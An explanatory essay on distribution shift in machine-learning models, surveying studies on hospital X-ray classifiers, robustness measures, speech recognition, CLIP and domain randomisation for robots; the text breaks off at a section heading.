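# Varied training data and planned responses to unfamiliar inputs as ways to make learned models robust to distribution shift

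## What distribution shift is, and two proposed remedies

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. A learned model is a rule that a computer has fitted to examples, each pairing an input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, with the right answer. Developers usually test the rule on examples they held back from the same collection. They can use the score to predict how well the rule will perform on similar data, but they learn very little from it about how well the rule will perform in another hospital, city or year.

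Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the problem on a medical task. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network run by Indiana University. They trained an image-recognition network to detect signs of pneumonia, once on NIH data, once on Mount Sinai data and once on both, and tested each version on X-rays it had not been trained on. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

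| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each model trained on one hospital's data did clearly worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Their smaller drops at Indiana could be chance, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a modest decline. The model trained on both hospitals' data fell from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana. That was still the highest of the three Indiana scores, though the margins of error overlap.

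The 0.931 is odd because the same model scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. It scored higher on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones did. A rule that rates every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, regardless of the lungs, scores 0.861 on the mixture. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly by using a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

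To test whether the pneumonia model used this, they built several training sets. Each had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on new data from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new data from those hospitals and 0.641 at Indiana.

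### Three kinds of shift

A statistical distribution describes what can turn up and how often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses $p_0$ for the training distribution and $p^*$ for the distribution the model meets after deployment. Both cover inputs $x$ and their right answers $y$, and $p^*$ can differ from $p_0$ in three ways.

- **The inputs change** (covariate shift). $p(x)$ changes while $p(y|x)$, the chance of each answer given the input, stays the same. An app learns to name garden flowers from photographs taken at noon, and its owner uses it at dusk. A rose is still a rose, but the pictures are darker.
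- **The frequency of the answers changes** (label shift). $p(y)$ changes while $p(x|y)$ stays the same. A symptom checker learns from patients in January and goes into use in July. Influenza causes the same cough as before, but far fewer of the people who cough have influenza.
- **The relation between input and answer changes** (concept shift). Here $p(y|x)$ itself changes, and for some other reason than that certain answers have become rarer. A model estimates the price of a flat from its size and address. Ten years later the same flat has a different price.

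Real cases mix these kinds of shift. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines at the bedsides of inpatients, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients, so the inputs differed. The frequency of pneumonia differed by a factor of almost thirty between Mount Sinai and NIH. The software that turned Mount Sinai's written reports into labels counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility, so similar images could have different labels. Zech and colleagues could not say how much each difference contributed.

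A change in only the number of sick patients does not affect the AUROC, which compares one sick patient with one healthy patient, or the sensitivity, which is the share of sick patients whom the model flags. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For one of the networks, the average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because radiologists had labelled the Hanoi images with more care. But the cut-off above which the model reports a finding did not transfer. At Stanford, its sensitivity for oedema, fluid in the lungs, dropped from 0.424 to 0.008. The model still ranked the oedema cases well but reported almost none of them. A change in the frequency of oedema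 could not by itself have caused this drop in sensitivity, so the images, the severity of the cases or the labelling must have changed too.

### Average error, domains and pooling

The usual way to train a model is to minimise its average error. A loss function $\ell$ assigns a number to each answer, large for a bad answer and small for a good one, and the training program adjusts the model $f$ to make the average over all $N$ training examples as small as it can:

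$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Training a model to minimise its average error on the training examples is called empirical risk minimisation. The formula doesn't include where each example came from. Researchers call one identifiable source or condition of data a domain, such as one hospital, one drawing style or one simulator setting. Pooling means merging the data from all training domains and minimising the average error over all of it, as Zech and colleagues did with data from NIH and Mount Sinai.

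Averaging lets large domains dominate. If 9,000 examples come from a hospital where the model errs 5% of the time and 1,000 from a hospital where it errs 30% of the time, the average error is 7.5%, which seems acceptable but is not close to the error rate at the second hospital. Averaging also means that training favours any feature that lowers the average error, whether or not the feature helps elsewhere. In the pooled X-ray data, the hospital of origin was such a feature.

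Domain generalisation aims to train a model on several domains so that it performs well on one it has never seen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) gives the standard definition. There are $M$ training domains, each with its own distribution $P_j(X,Y)$, and the goal is to find the function $f$ with the smallest expected loss on an unseen test distribution $P_{te}$, which differs from all of them. Nobody can compute this loss during training, because no data from $P_{te}$ are available. Every method therefore has to minimise something else and rely on its connection to the test loss. Pooling minimises the plain average loss over the training domains, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, included it in the test suite on which they compared more elaborate methods.

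Data from outside the training distribution are called out-of-distribution. The term can describe a whole test set, such as all the X-rays from Indiana, or a single input of a kind that the training distributions did not cover, such as a photograph of a cat sent to a pneumonia detector. Either can occur without the other. For example, even if every patient at the July clinic looks like some patient from January, the symptom checker will still diagnose influenza too often.

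### Effective robustness and "accuracy on the line"

If a new training method raises a model's accuracy on shifted data, it may have made the model more robust to the shift or better at the task everywhere. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that separates the two, and uses two hypothetical models to show why it is needed. Model A has 80% accuracy on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, while Model B has 90% and 76%. Model B is more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for Model A.

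Their measure needs a baseline, and they took it from 78 image classifiers that other researchers had trained in standard ways on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They plotted each classifier's accuracy on the ordinary test set against its accuracy on a shifted one, such as ImageNetV2, for which another team had collected new photographs by closely following the original procedure. The points lay almost exactly on a line. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line gives for an ordinary accuracy of $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

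$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)).$$

Suppose the line gives 72% for models with 80% ordinary accuracy and 82% for models with 90%. Model A has an effective robustness of 75 − 72 = +3 points, and Model B has 76 − 82 = −6 points. A standard model scores about zero, regardless of its ordinary accuracy.

A method can raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate on both test sets, so high effective robustness can be worthless in practice. Taori and colleagues found this in networks hardened against tiny deliberate changes to pixels. On a test of staying correct across neighbouring video frames, the hardened networks had 6.7 points of effective robustness on average, but hardening lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points for one common type of network. The researchers therefore also measure relative robustness, which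 is the shifted accuracy with the new method minus the shifted accuracy without it, and a useful method makes both measures positive.

All this depends on the line existing. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested for it with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks, and found it for many shifts after rescaling both axes so that a step from 98% to 99% takes up far more room than a step from 50% to 51%. A straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNetV2, and for 98.4% on satellite images from later years. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it accounted for 88.1% among models first trained on ImageNet but only 53.6% among the rest. Longer training, different settings or more data from the same distribution moved a model along the line but not off it.

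Why should there be a line at all? Older theory put a limit on how far the two accuracies could differ and gave no reason for them to move together. Miller and colleagues worked out a simple case in which they do. Take two classes of points in a space with $d$ dimensions, one scattered around a centre $\mu$ and the other around $-\mu$, both with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary. If $\theta$ is the direction at right angles to the boundary, with length 1, the classifier's accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply the centre by $\alpha$, multiply the spread by $\gamma$ and push the centre a distance $c$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The accuracy becomes

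$$\Phi\left(\frac{\alpha\,\theta\cdot\mu + c\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}\right).$$

In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand, so $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is close to zero and the second term drops out. What remains is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}),$$

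a straight line on the stretched axes, and the same line for every linear classifier. (With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$ it turns 80% into about 72% and 90% into about 82%, as in the example above.) The argument has a condition: the classifier must know nothing about $\Delta$. A model whose training data contained some hint of the coming shift could end up above the line.

The line is an observed regularity that sometimes fails. Miller and colleagues found no usable line when models looked for tumour tissue on slides from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. A good line for a whole test set can also hide failures within it. In several standard benchmarks, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*,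 found coherent subsets, some with more than half of the shifted examples, in which models with higher ordinary accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts like the metal token. The line disappears under those conditions. So effective robustness is a sound measure where someone has checked that the line holds for the shift in question, and even then it describes an average over the test set.

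### The two proposals of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour of machine-learning systems. Its seventh section covers distribution shift. The running example is a cleaning robot trained on factory floors and then used in an office, where its harsh cleaning agents do damage and it may try to wash a pet with soap. Amodei and colleagues worry most that such a system can be confident when it is wrong. For example, a medical classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence never sends the case to a doctor for checking.

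They assume that developers have plenty of labelled data from $p_0$ and little or none from $p^*$. They want the model to often perform well on $p^*$, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can take conservative action or request human input.

Much of the section reviews statistical methods that rely on an assumption to perform well. For instance, if only the distribution of inputs has changed, a developer can weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. The weights become very unstable unless the two distributions are close. Worse, developers can't test the assumption without labelled data from $p^*$, so the method may fail without their noticing. The section also includes two short proposals that need weaker assumptions.

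One proposed remedy is to train on multiple distributions, in the hope that a model that works on many of them will also work on a new one. Amodei and colleagues offer little argument for this beyond one author's experience with speech recognition. They describe it partly as an engineering programme of finding a reliable way to collect a representative set of training distributions, then testing the model hard on distributions that differ substantially from all of them.

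The other remedy is to decide how the system should respond once it has detected that it is out of distribution. The natural response is to ask a person. But when the output is complicated, such as a whole transcript, it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time to ask. Declining to answer so that a person or a simpler system can take over is now called abstention. For emergencies, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points to work on what is now often called a fallback policy, a behaviour known to be safe though less useful. It reports that no known work had yet connected such policies to a detector of unfamiliar conditions. A system that can act has further options. A robot that cannot make out a command in a noisy room can move closer to the speaker, and one that is unsure of a dangerous procedure can try it first where little is at stake.

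Amodei and colleagues treated the two proposals as compatible. They noted that even a developer who trains on many distributions still needs a way to detect situations the training data did not cover and to respond appropriately. Training on varied data mainly helps a model perform well, and largely leaves unmet the need to detect when it is performing badly.

Researchers have since disagreed about where most of the effort should go, with three main views. Advocates of broad data think that the variety of the training data matters most, and that pooling the data is a good enough way to use it. Advocates of domain-aware training think that variety helps only if the learning method uses the differences between domains to tell features that hold across domains from those specific to one. Advocates of detection and response, including Plaut in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, think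 that some shift is inevitable, so a system must notice it and then act cautiously.

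## The case for training on broad and varied data

Advocates of broad data point out that a model trained and tested on the same collection can raise its score by learning quirks that don't help it elsewhere. Developers usually train a speech model on one part of a collection of recordings and test it on another part, while a person who transcribes the test recordings has usually had no practice on that collection. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that the model's score and the person's measure different abilities. They found that models trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, matched or beat a person on LibriSpeech but made roughly twice as many errors as the person on other collections of speech.

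Advocates of broad training data argue that models fail under shift mainly because developers train them on too few kinds of data, and that pooling many kinds solves the problem without any special learning method. A survey, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), describes scale and diversity as potentially "a powerful substitute for meticulously curated datasets and complex training objectives". Advocates can also cite Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), who note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that years of work on training methods had brought no gain in robustness on ImageNetV2, or on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects at random angles and against random backgrounds. The gains came with models trained on captioned pictures from the web.

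### Two ways in which variety can help

Training on varied data is the simpler of the two ways to make a model robust to distribution shift. The more domains the training data covers, the fewer conditions of use are new to the model. For example, if a speech model has trained on phone calls, recordings made in kitchens and Scottish speakers, a Scottish caller in a kitchen is a fairly ordinary input. Broad coverage reduces the amount of shift the model encounters, but it doesn't make the model better at handling shift.

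Variety can also make shortcuts unprofitable. Suppose a model must tell dogs from cats in pictures from two photo studios. Studio A puts 95% of its dogs in front of a green screen and 95% of its cats in front of a blue one. Studio B picks the screen at random. The model can go by the colour of the screen, or by the shape of the animal, which gives the right answer 90% of the time in either studio. The two rules have these error rates:

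| Rule | Studio A | Studio B | Both, in equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the screen | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Shape of the animal | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A model trained only on Studio A's pictures learns to go by background colour, because that rule makes half as many errors there as going by shape. When the two studios' pictures are pooled, the shape rule makes fewer errors, so the model learns that one instead. At a third studio that photographs its dogs in front of blue, the colour rule would be wrong almost every time, and the shape rule still only 10% of the time. Data from Studio B can therefore improve the model at a studio that resembles neither A nor B.

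If a share $q$ of the data comes from Studio B, the colour rule has an average error of $5(1-q) + 50q = 5 + 45q$ per cent. This exceeds the shape rule's 10% only when $q$ is above one ninth, so a smaller share from B still leaves the shortcut with the lower error.

A model that can tell the studios apart, say by the floor, can still use colour in A and shape in B. Its error is then 7.5%, lower than with shape alone. The pneumonia network in the previous section could do the same, because hospitals are easy to recognise in X-rays. Adding more domains reduces the benefit of this strategy. With a hundred equally large studios, of which only A has informative screens, it lowers the average error from 10% to just 9.95%. But adding studios doesn't help if all of them put dogs in front of green.

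If varied training data works only by covering more conditions, it helps only in conditions that resemble something in the training data, and developers have to anticipate them. If it also removes shortcuts, it should help in some conditions they didn't anticipate.

### Where the variety comes from

The most direct method is to collect data from many sources. In speech recognition, developers have merged existing collections. Radford and colleagues describe one such mixture, SpeechStew, which combined seven collections totaling 5,140 hours of speech. Careful transcripts are expensive, so developers soon run out of transcribed speech to add.

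Augmentation means altering existing examples without changing the right answer. A developer can add street noise to a recording, or crop a photograph. In the studio example, a program could cut out each animal and paste it onto a screen of random colour, which would make Studio A's pictures look more like Studio B's. Augmentation takes little effort, but it supplies only the variations a developer thinks of and can imitate well.

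Training on web-scale data relies on variety that people have already published. Photographs on the web often come with captions, and many videos come with transcripts, so developers don't have to label them. These labels are noisy, however, and errors in transcripts don't add useful variety. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters, starting from about 2 million hours of English audio with transcripts from the web. A small model trained on all of it got 37.2% of words wrong on average over 14 test collections. Many of the transcripts were the output of other speech recognisers, and repeated lines were a common sign of this. Discarding every transcript with a repeated line removed 40% of the data and reduced the error to 22.7%. Broad data therefore still needs curation, even if only by simple automatic filters.

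### The evidence from speech recognition

The proposal in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* draws on experience with speech recognition, for which the paper cites Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu. Dario Amodei worked on both. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) trained the English version of the system on 11,940 hours of speech. The data consisted of 80 hours of newspaper articles read aloud, 960 hours of audiobooks, 2,300 hours of conversations from two public collections, and 8,600 hours of Baidu's own recordings. They also added background noise to a random 40% of the utterances. More noise than that made training harder, and less left the system weaker on noisy speech.

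The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. On clean audiobooks, Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 5.33%, against 5.83% for paid human transcribers. The tests more relevant to distribution shift used collections that were not among its training sources. On recordings made in buses, cafés and streets, its error rate was 21.79%, compared with 11.84% for people and 67.94% for Baidu's previous system. On recordings of volunteers with Indian accents, its error rate was 22.44%, close to the 22.15% for people and well below the previous system's 45.35%. Deep Speech 2 had a deeper network than the previous system as well as more data, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the data alone.

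Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues at Baidu also trained the same network on random subsets of the data. Increasing the data from 120 to 12,000 hours cut the error from 29.23% to 8.46% on ordinary speech and from 50.97% to 13.59% on noisy speech. The noisy error stayed between 60% and 75% above the ordinary one. A random subset has roughly the same mix of sources as the whole, so this experiment mainly measures the effect of quantity. The team suspected that the number of contexts (speakers, rooms, microphones, kinds of noise) mattered as much as the number of hours, but could not check because they had no labels for the contexts.

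Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a much larger test of the same idea. Radford and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the web, of which about a third was speech in other languages or translation into English. They then tested it on standard speech datasets that it had not been trained on, and compared it with a wav2vec 2.0 model that had been adapted to LibriSpeech and had the same error rate on that dataset.

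| Test collection | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean audiobooks | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Newspaper articles read aloud | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Interviews in African American English | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average of 13 collections other than clean LibriSpeech | 29.3% | 12.8% |

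The two models look equal on LibriSpeech alone, but Whisper has far higher effective robustness. Even the smallest Whisper model, with an error of 6.7% on LibriSpeech, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other collections. The team at first used no augmentation and relied on the variety of the recordings, but added some for the later version that produced the scores in the table.

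Whisper's accuracy across languages seems to depend on how well its training data covered each one. The error in a language halved for every 16-fold increase in the hours of training data for that language, and on a logarithmic scale, the amount of data accounted for 83% of the variation in error. Several languages with unfamiliar scripts and few relatives in the training data, such as Hebrew and Korean, did worse than expected from their hours of data. Training on hundreds of thousands of hours of other languages evidently did not fully make up for a shortage of data in the language itself.

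It is unclear whether Whisper's robustness came from the variety of its training data or the quantity. When Radford and colleagues trained a mid-sized model on random fractions of the data, its average error in English fell from 30.5% at 3,405 hours to 10.9% at 54,486 hours. Adding the remaining 626,000 hours lowered it by only one more percentage point. Perhaps a random sample of 54,000 hours from the web already contains most of the common voices, rooms and microphones. Radford and colleagues offer other explanations, including that the models were too small or trained too briefly to benefit from more data, or that they were already close to human accuracy.

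Ngo and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They trained the same network on either filtered web recordings or a mixture of academic collections, for the same total number of hours. On the two test collections that did not overlap with the academic mixture, the web-trained models made fewer errors and had higher effective robustness. The comparison is imperfect because there were only 113,000 hours of academic data, so the longer runs repeated the academic recordings two or four times, while the web recordings were always new. Quantity alone had little effect in their experiments. Increasing the web data from 50,000 to a million hours lowered a small model's error by 2.1 points on short recordings and 0.6 points on long ones.

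### CLIP and the search for a cause

The best-known example for images is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that each picture's numerical description would be closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the one closest to the photograph. CLIP can therefore classify ImageNet's test images without training on ImageNet.

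CLIP's developers tested it on seven sets of shifted images, including sketches and video frames, and found that it cut the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75% compared with standard ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues reported that accuracy dropped by 6 points on ImageNetV2 for CLIP and by 12 for most ImageNet models. CLIP's robustness also depended on not training it on ImageNet. When its developers adapted it to ImageNet's training images, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted sets did not improve.

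CLIP differed from earlier models in many ways, so it was unclear at first what made it robust. Its developers had found that the type and size of the network made no difference. Fang and colleagues examined five other possible causes: the number of training images, the choice of those images, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the loss function.

They ruled out the number of images by citing the earlier finding that more data from the same distribution moves a model only along the line.

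To test the role of language in training, the team built a new dataset. Much of ImageNet comes from the photo site Flickr, so they could recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained the same image network on these pictures twice, once with the captions, as in CLIP, and once with ordinary category labels. Both versions fell on roughly the same line, far below CLIP, whereas the caption-trained version should have been above the line if captions made models robust. To check whether half a million captions were too few to learn anything useful from language, the team started from the text network of the finished CLIP, which had already seen 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

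They then ran the reverse test, using data on which CLIP-style training does produce robust models. They took an image network that had learned from the pictures alone in YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr, by matching altered copies of the same picture. To turn it into a classifier, they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories and used the 1.7 million pictures with exactly one match as labelled examples. They used no language model. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP-style training on the full set. Both classifiers are weak, but their effective robustness was similar, and higher than that of models trained on ImageNet.

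The role of language at test time was easier to study because it needed no new training. The team varied CLIP's candidate captions in more than a hundred ways, including putting random words around the category name. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy overall. Mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses had the same effect.

The remaining possible explanation was the loss function. CLIP uses a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for representing an image and its matching caption similarly and mismatched pairs differently. Fang and colleagues examined several models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet pictures with related methods, and found that they had little or no effective robustness. They concluded that the choice of training images explained nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers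 use varied pictures that nobody had sorted into categories.

This is strong evidence that the training images matter, but somewhat weaker evidence that their variety does, because Fang and colleagues did not isolate variety. ImageNet and YFCC-15M both draw heavily on Flickr, but they differ in how their builders selected the pictures as well as in how varied they are.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on datasets of comparable size with different mixtures of image styles, then tested how well the models named the objects in sketches. Accuracy was 19.5% when the training images were almost all natural photographs, 30.1% when they also included clip art, paintings, infographics and quick doodles but still no sketches, and 44.3% when sketches of the tested objects were added as well.

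The gain of about 11 points from other styles is hard to attribute to coverage in the narrow sense, since the added data contained no sketches. But some of the added styles resemble sketches, and Kempf and colleagues found that certain styles helped much more than others and a few did slight harm. The further 14 points came from including the test condition itself, which is coverage. The original CLIP also had plenty of coverage, because its training data contained many drawings and other non-photographic images.

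Their results also qualify the conclusion about language. Adding styles made both CLIP and ordinary classifiers more robust, but CLIP remained the more robust of the two, possibly because captions carry more information than category labels. Variety did not help with quick doodles. A model trained on many styles, and on doodles of some objects, recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those objects but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects. It seems to have learned doodles separately from the other styles, which is similar to the loophole in the studio example.

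### Where speech systems stand now

Current speech recognisers are very good on clean speech and uneven elsewhere. In *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested leading commercial and open systems on 690 hours of mostly spontaneous speech from YouTube. The system that did best on Indonesian sentences read aloud, from an older test called FLEURS, had an error rate of 2.94% there and 22.91% on Indonesian from YouTube. The lowest error rate of any system on the YouTube Indonesian was 14.87%. For accented English, the lowest error rate was 7.04% with Indian speakers and 23.68% with Scottish speakers. Each accent has its own recordings, so differences in noise or topic may explain part of that gap.

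Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, kept the words and speakers fixed and changed only the sound. Averaged over seven systems, the error on English sentences read aloud rose from 4.1% to 15.8% with a simulated distant microphone, to 6.7% with short bursts of noise between phrases, and only to 5.2% with mobile phone compression. In spontaneous English conversation, the same bursts raised the error from 19.9% to 87.6%. In Japanese conversation, they raised it above 100%, which can happen when systems write down words that nobody spoke. Robustness to one condition, or in one language, did not reliably carry over to another.

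Advocates of broad data can read these numbers as gaps in coverage, and some evidence supports them. On British speech, the systems compared in *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) average 6.0% error in clean conditions and 28.6% when several disturbances combine. Models with extra training on telephone speech narrowed their gap on telephone speech. The paper links one system's weakness to less varied training audio, but also to its small size. Some developers are responding with more augmentation. *Mega-ASR* (2026) simulates seven kinds of acoustic damage, such as echo and dropouts, calibrates each simulation against real recordings, and combines them in 54 ways to make 2.4 million training clips. Qwen3-ASR, one of the strongest current systems, averages 35% error on these clips.

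A sceptic would answer that if systems with this much training still need separate examples of echo, distance and Scottish speech, they have learned to handle a long list of conditions but have not learned a general skill of recognising speech across them. The speech results are consistent with both readings. Developers of commercial systems seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a difficult condition was missing from the data or was included and remained difficult.

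### What the view predicts

Suppose a hospital network can pay for 10,000 more labelled X-rays. If variety is the main reason extra data helps, images from ten new hospitals should improve accuracy at an eleventh new hospital more than the same number of images from hospitals already in the training set. If both sets help equally, the improvement came from the number of images.

If variety removes shortcuts, at least part of its benefit should also remain when developers take out all training data that resembles the test condition. If the benefit disappears, variety helps only by covering the test condition, and developers can prepare a model only for conditions that somebody has foreseen or recorded.

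The view also implies that, given the same varied data, a method that uses the domain labels should do little better on an unseen domain than one that pools the data and ignores the labels. The view would be weakened if methods that use the labels consistently did much better, especially in cases like the two studios, where a model can recognise the domain and keep its shortcut.

Finally, broader training should make unfamiliar inputs rarer and mistakes on them less frequent, so a system would need to fall back on a person or a safe default less often. This argument is only about how often a model fails, and it does not imply that the model will be less confident when it is still wrong.

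## Varied simulations and real settings in the training of robots and game-playing agents

An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can cause distribution shift through its own errors, even in an unchanged environment, because each action affects what it sees next. A speech recogniser's mistakes, by contrast, do not affect the next recording it receives. Suppose a self-driving car has learned from recordings of a good driver, and it drifts towards the kerb. Its cameras now show a view that is missing from the recordings, because the good driver never drifted. The car is therefore more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it still further from its training data.

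In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) calculate how mistakes can compound when a policy, the rule an agent uses to pick its actions, has learned by imitating an expert. In the situations the expert gets into, the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$. If mistakes had no effect on later situations, the policy would make $T\epsilon$ of them on average in a task of $T$ steps. But in the worst case, one mistake leads to a mistake at every later step, and the expected total can grow as fast as $T^2\epsilon$. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that raises the limit on the expected total from 0.1 mistakes to 10.

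Their remedy, called DAgger, varies the training data. The policy first learns from the expert's recordings. Then it acts, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. The developer adds these answers to the data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. Under some assumptions, the extra cost then grows only as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ is small if the car can steer back, but if the mistake sends it off a bridge, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that asking the expert during training does not help in the worst case. Many teams have found that DAgger helps in practice, though *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that some of this benefit may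 be unrelated to the length of the task.

Other agents are trained by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for good results. They encounter the results of their own mistakes during training, but only in the training environment, so they can still fail in a different one.

### Domain randomisation

Trial and error on a real robot is slow and can break it, so developers often train robots in a simulator. No simulator gets friction, motor delays and lighting exactly right. Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's appearance and physics at random during training, so that reality looks like one more variation. It works as follows:

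1. The developer chooses which parameters to vary and a range for each. For a policy that uses cameras, these may include lighting, textures and the position of the camera. For the physics, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists masses, friction, motor strength, delays, sensor noise and outside disturbances as common choices.
2. At the start of each episode, meaning one attempt at the task, the program draws a random value for every parameter.
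3. The policy attempts the task in that version of the world, and the training program adjusts it according to the reward.
4. The program repeats this for a very large number of episodes, always with the same policy.

If $\phi$ stands for one setting of all the parameters, $p$ for the distribution they come from and $R(\pi,\phi)$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ earns in that setting, training looks for

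$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim p}\,[R(\pi,\phi)].$$

Each setting is a domain and the formula is an average over domains, so domain randomisation is a form of pooling, with as many domains as the simulator can produce. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) gives the usual condition for success, that the ranges include the real robot's values. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that a range is of little use if the program almost never draws values near the true one.

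Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) reported an early success in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They used only simulated images to train networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. Each simulated image had new lights, a slightly different camera position, up to ten other objects and crude random textures of plain colours, gradients or checker patterns. On 480 real photographs of eight geometric objects, the networks' average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so some of the gap between simulation and reality remained. A robot arm that used two of the best networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

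They also removed one kind of variation at a time. When the training images contained no other objects, the error was 1.5 cm for an object alone on the table. With other objects present, it was 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. This is the effect of coverage, since the network handled clutter only if it had trained on it. Variety also mattered for the random textures, which were not meant to be realistic. With the number of images fixed at 10,000, accuracy was much worse when there were fewer than 1,000 different textures. Random textures keep the network from using colour as a shortcut, as the random screens did in the photo studio example.

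### Automatic randomisation and the Rubik's Cube

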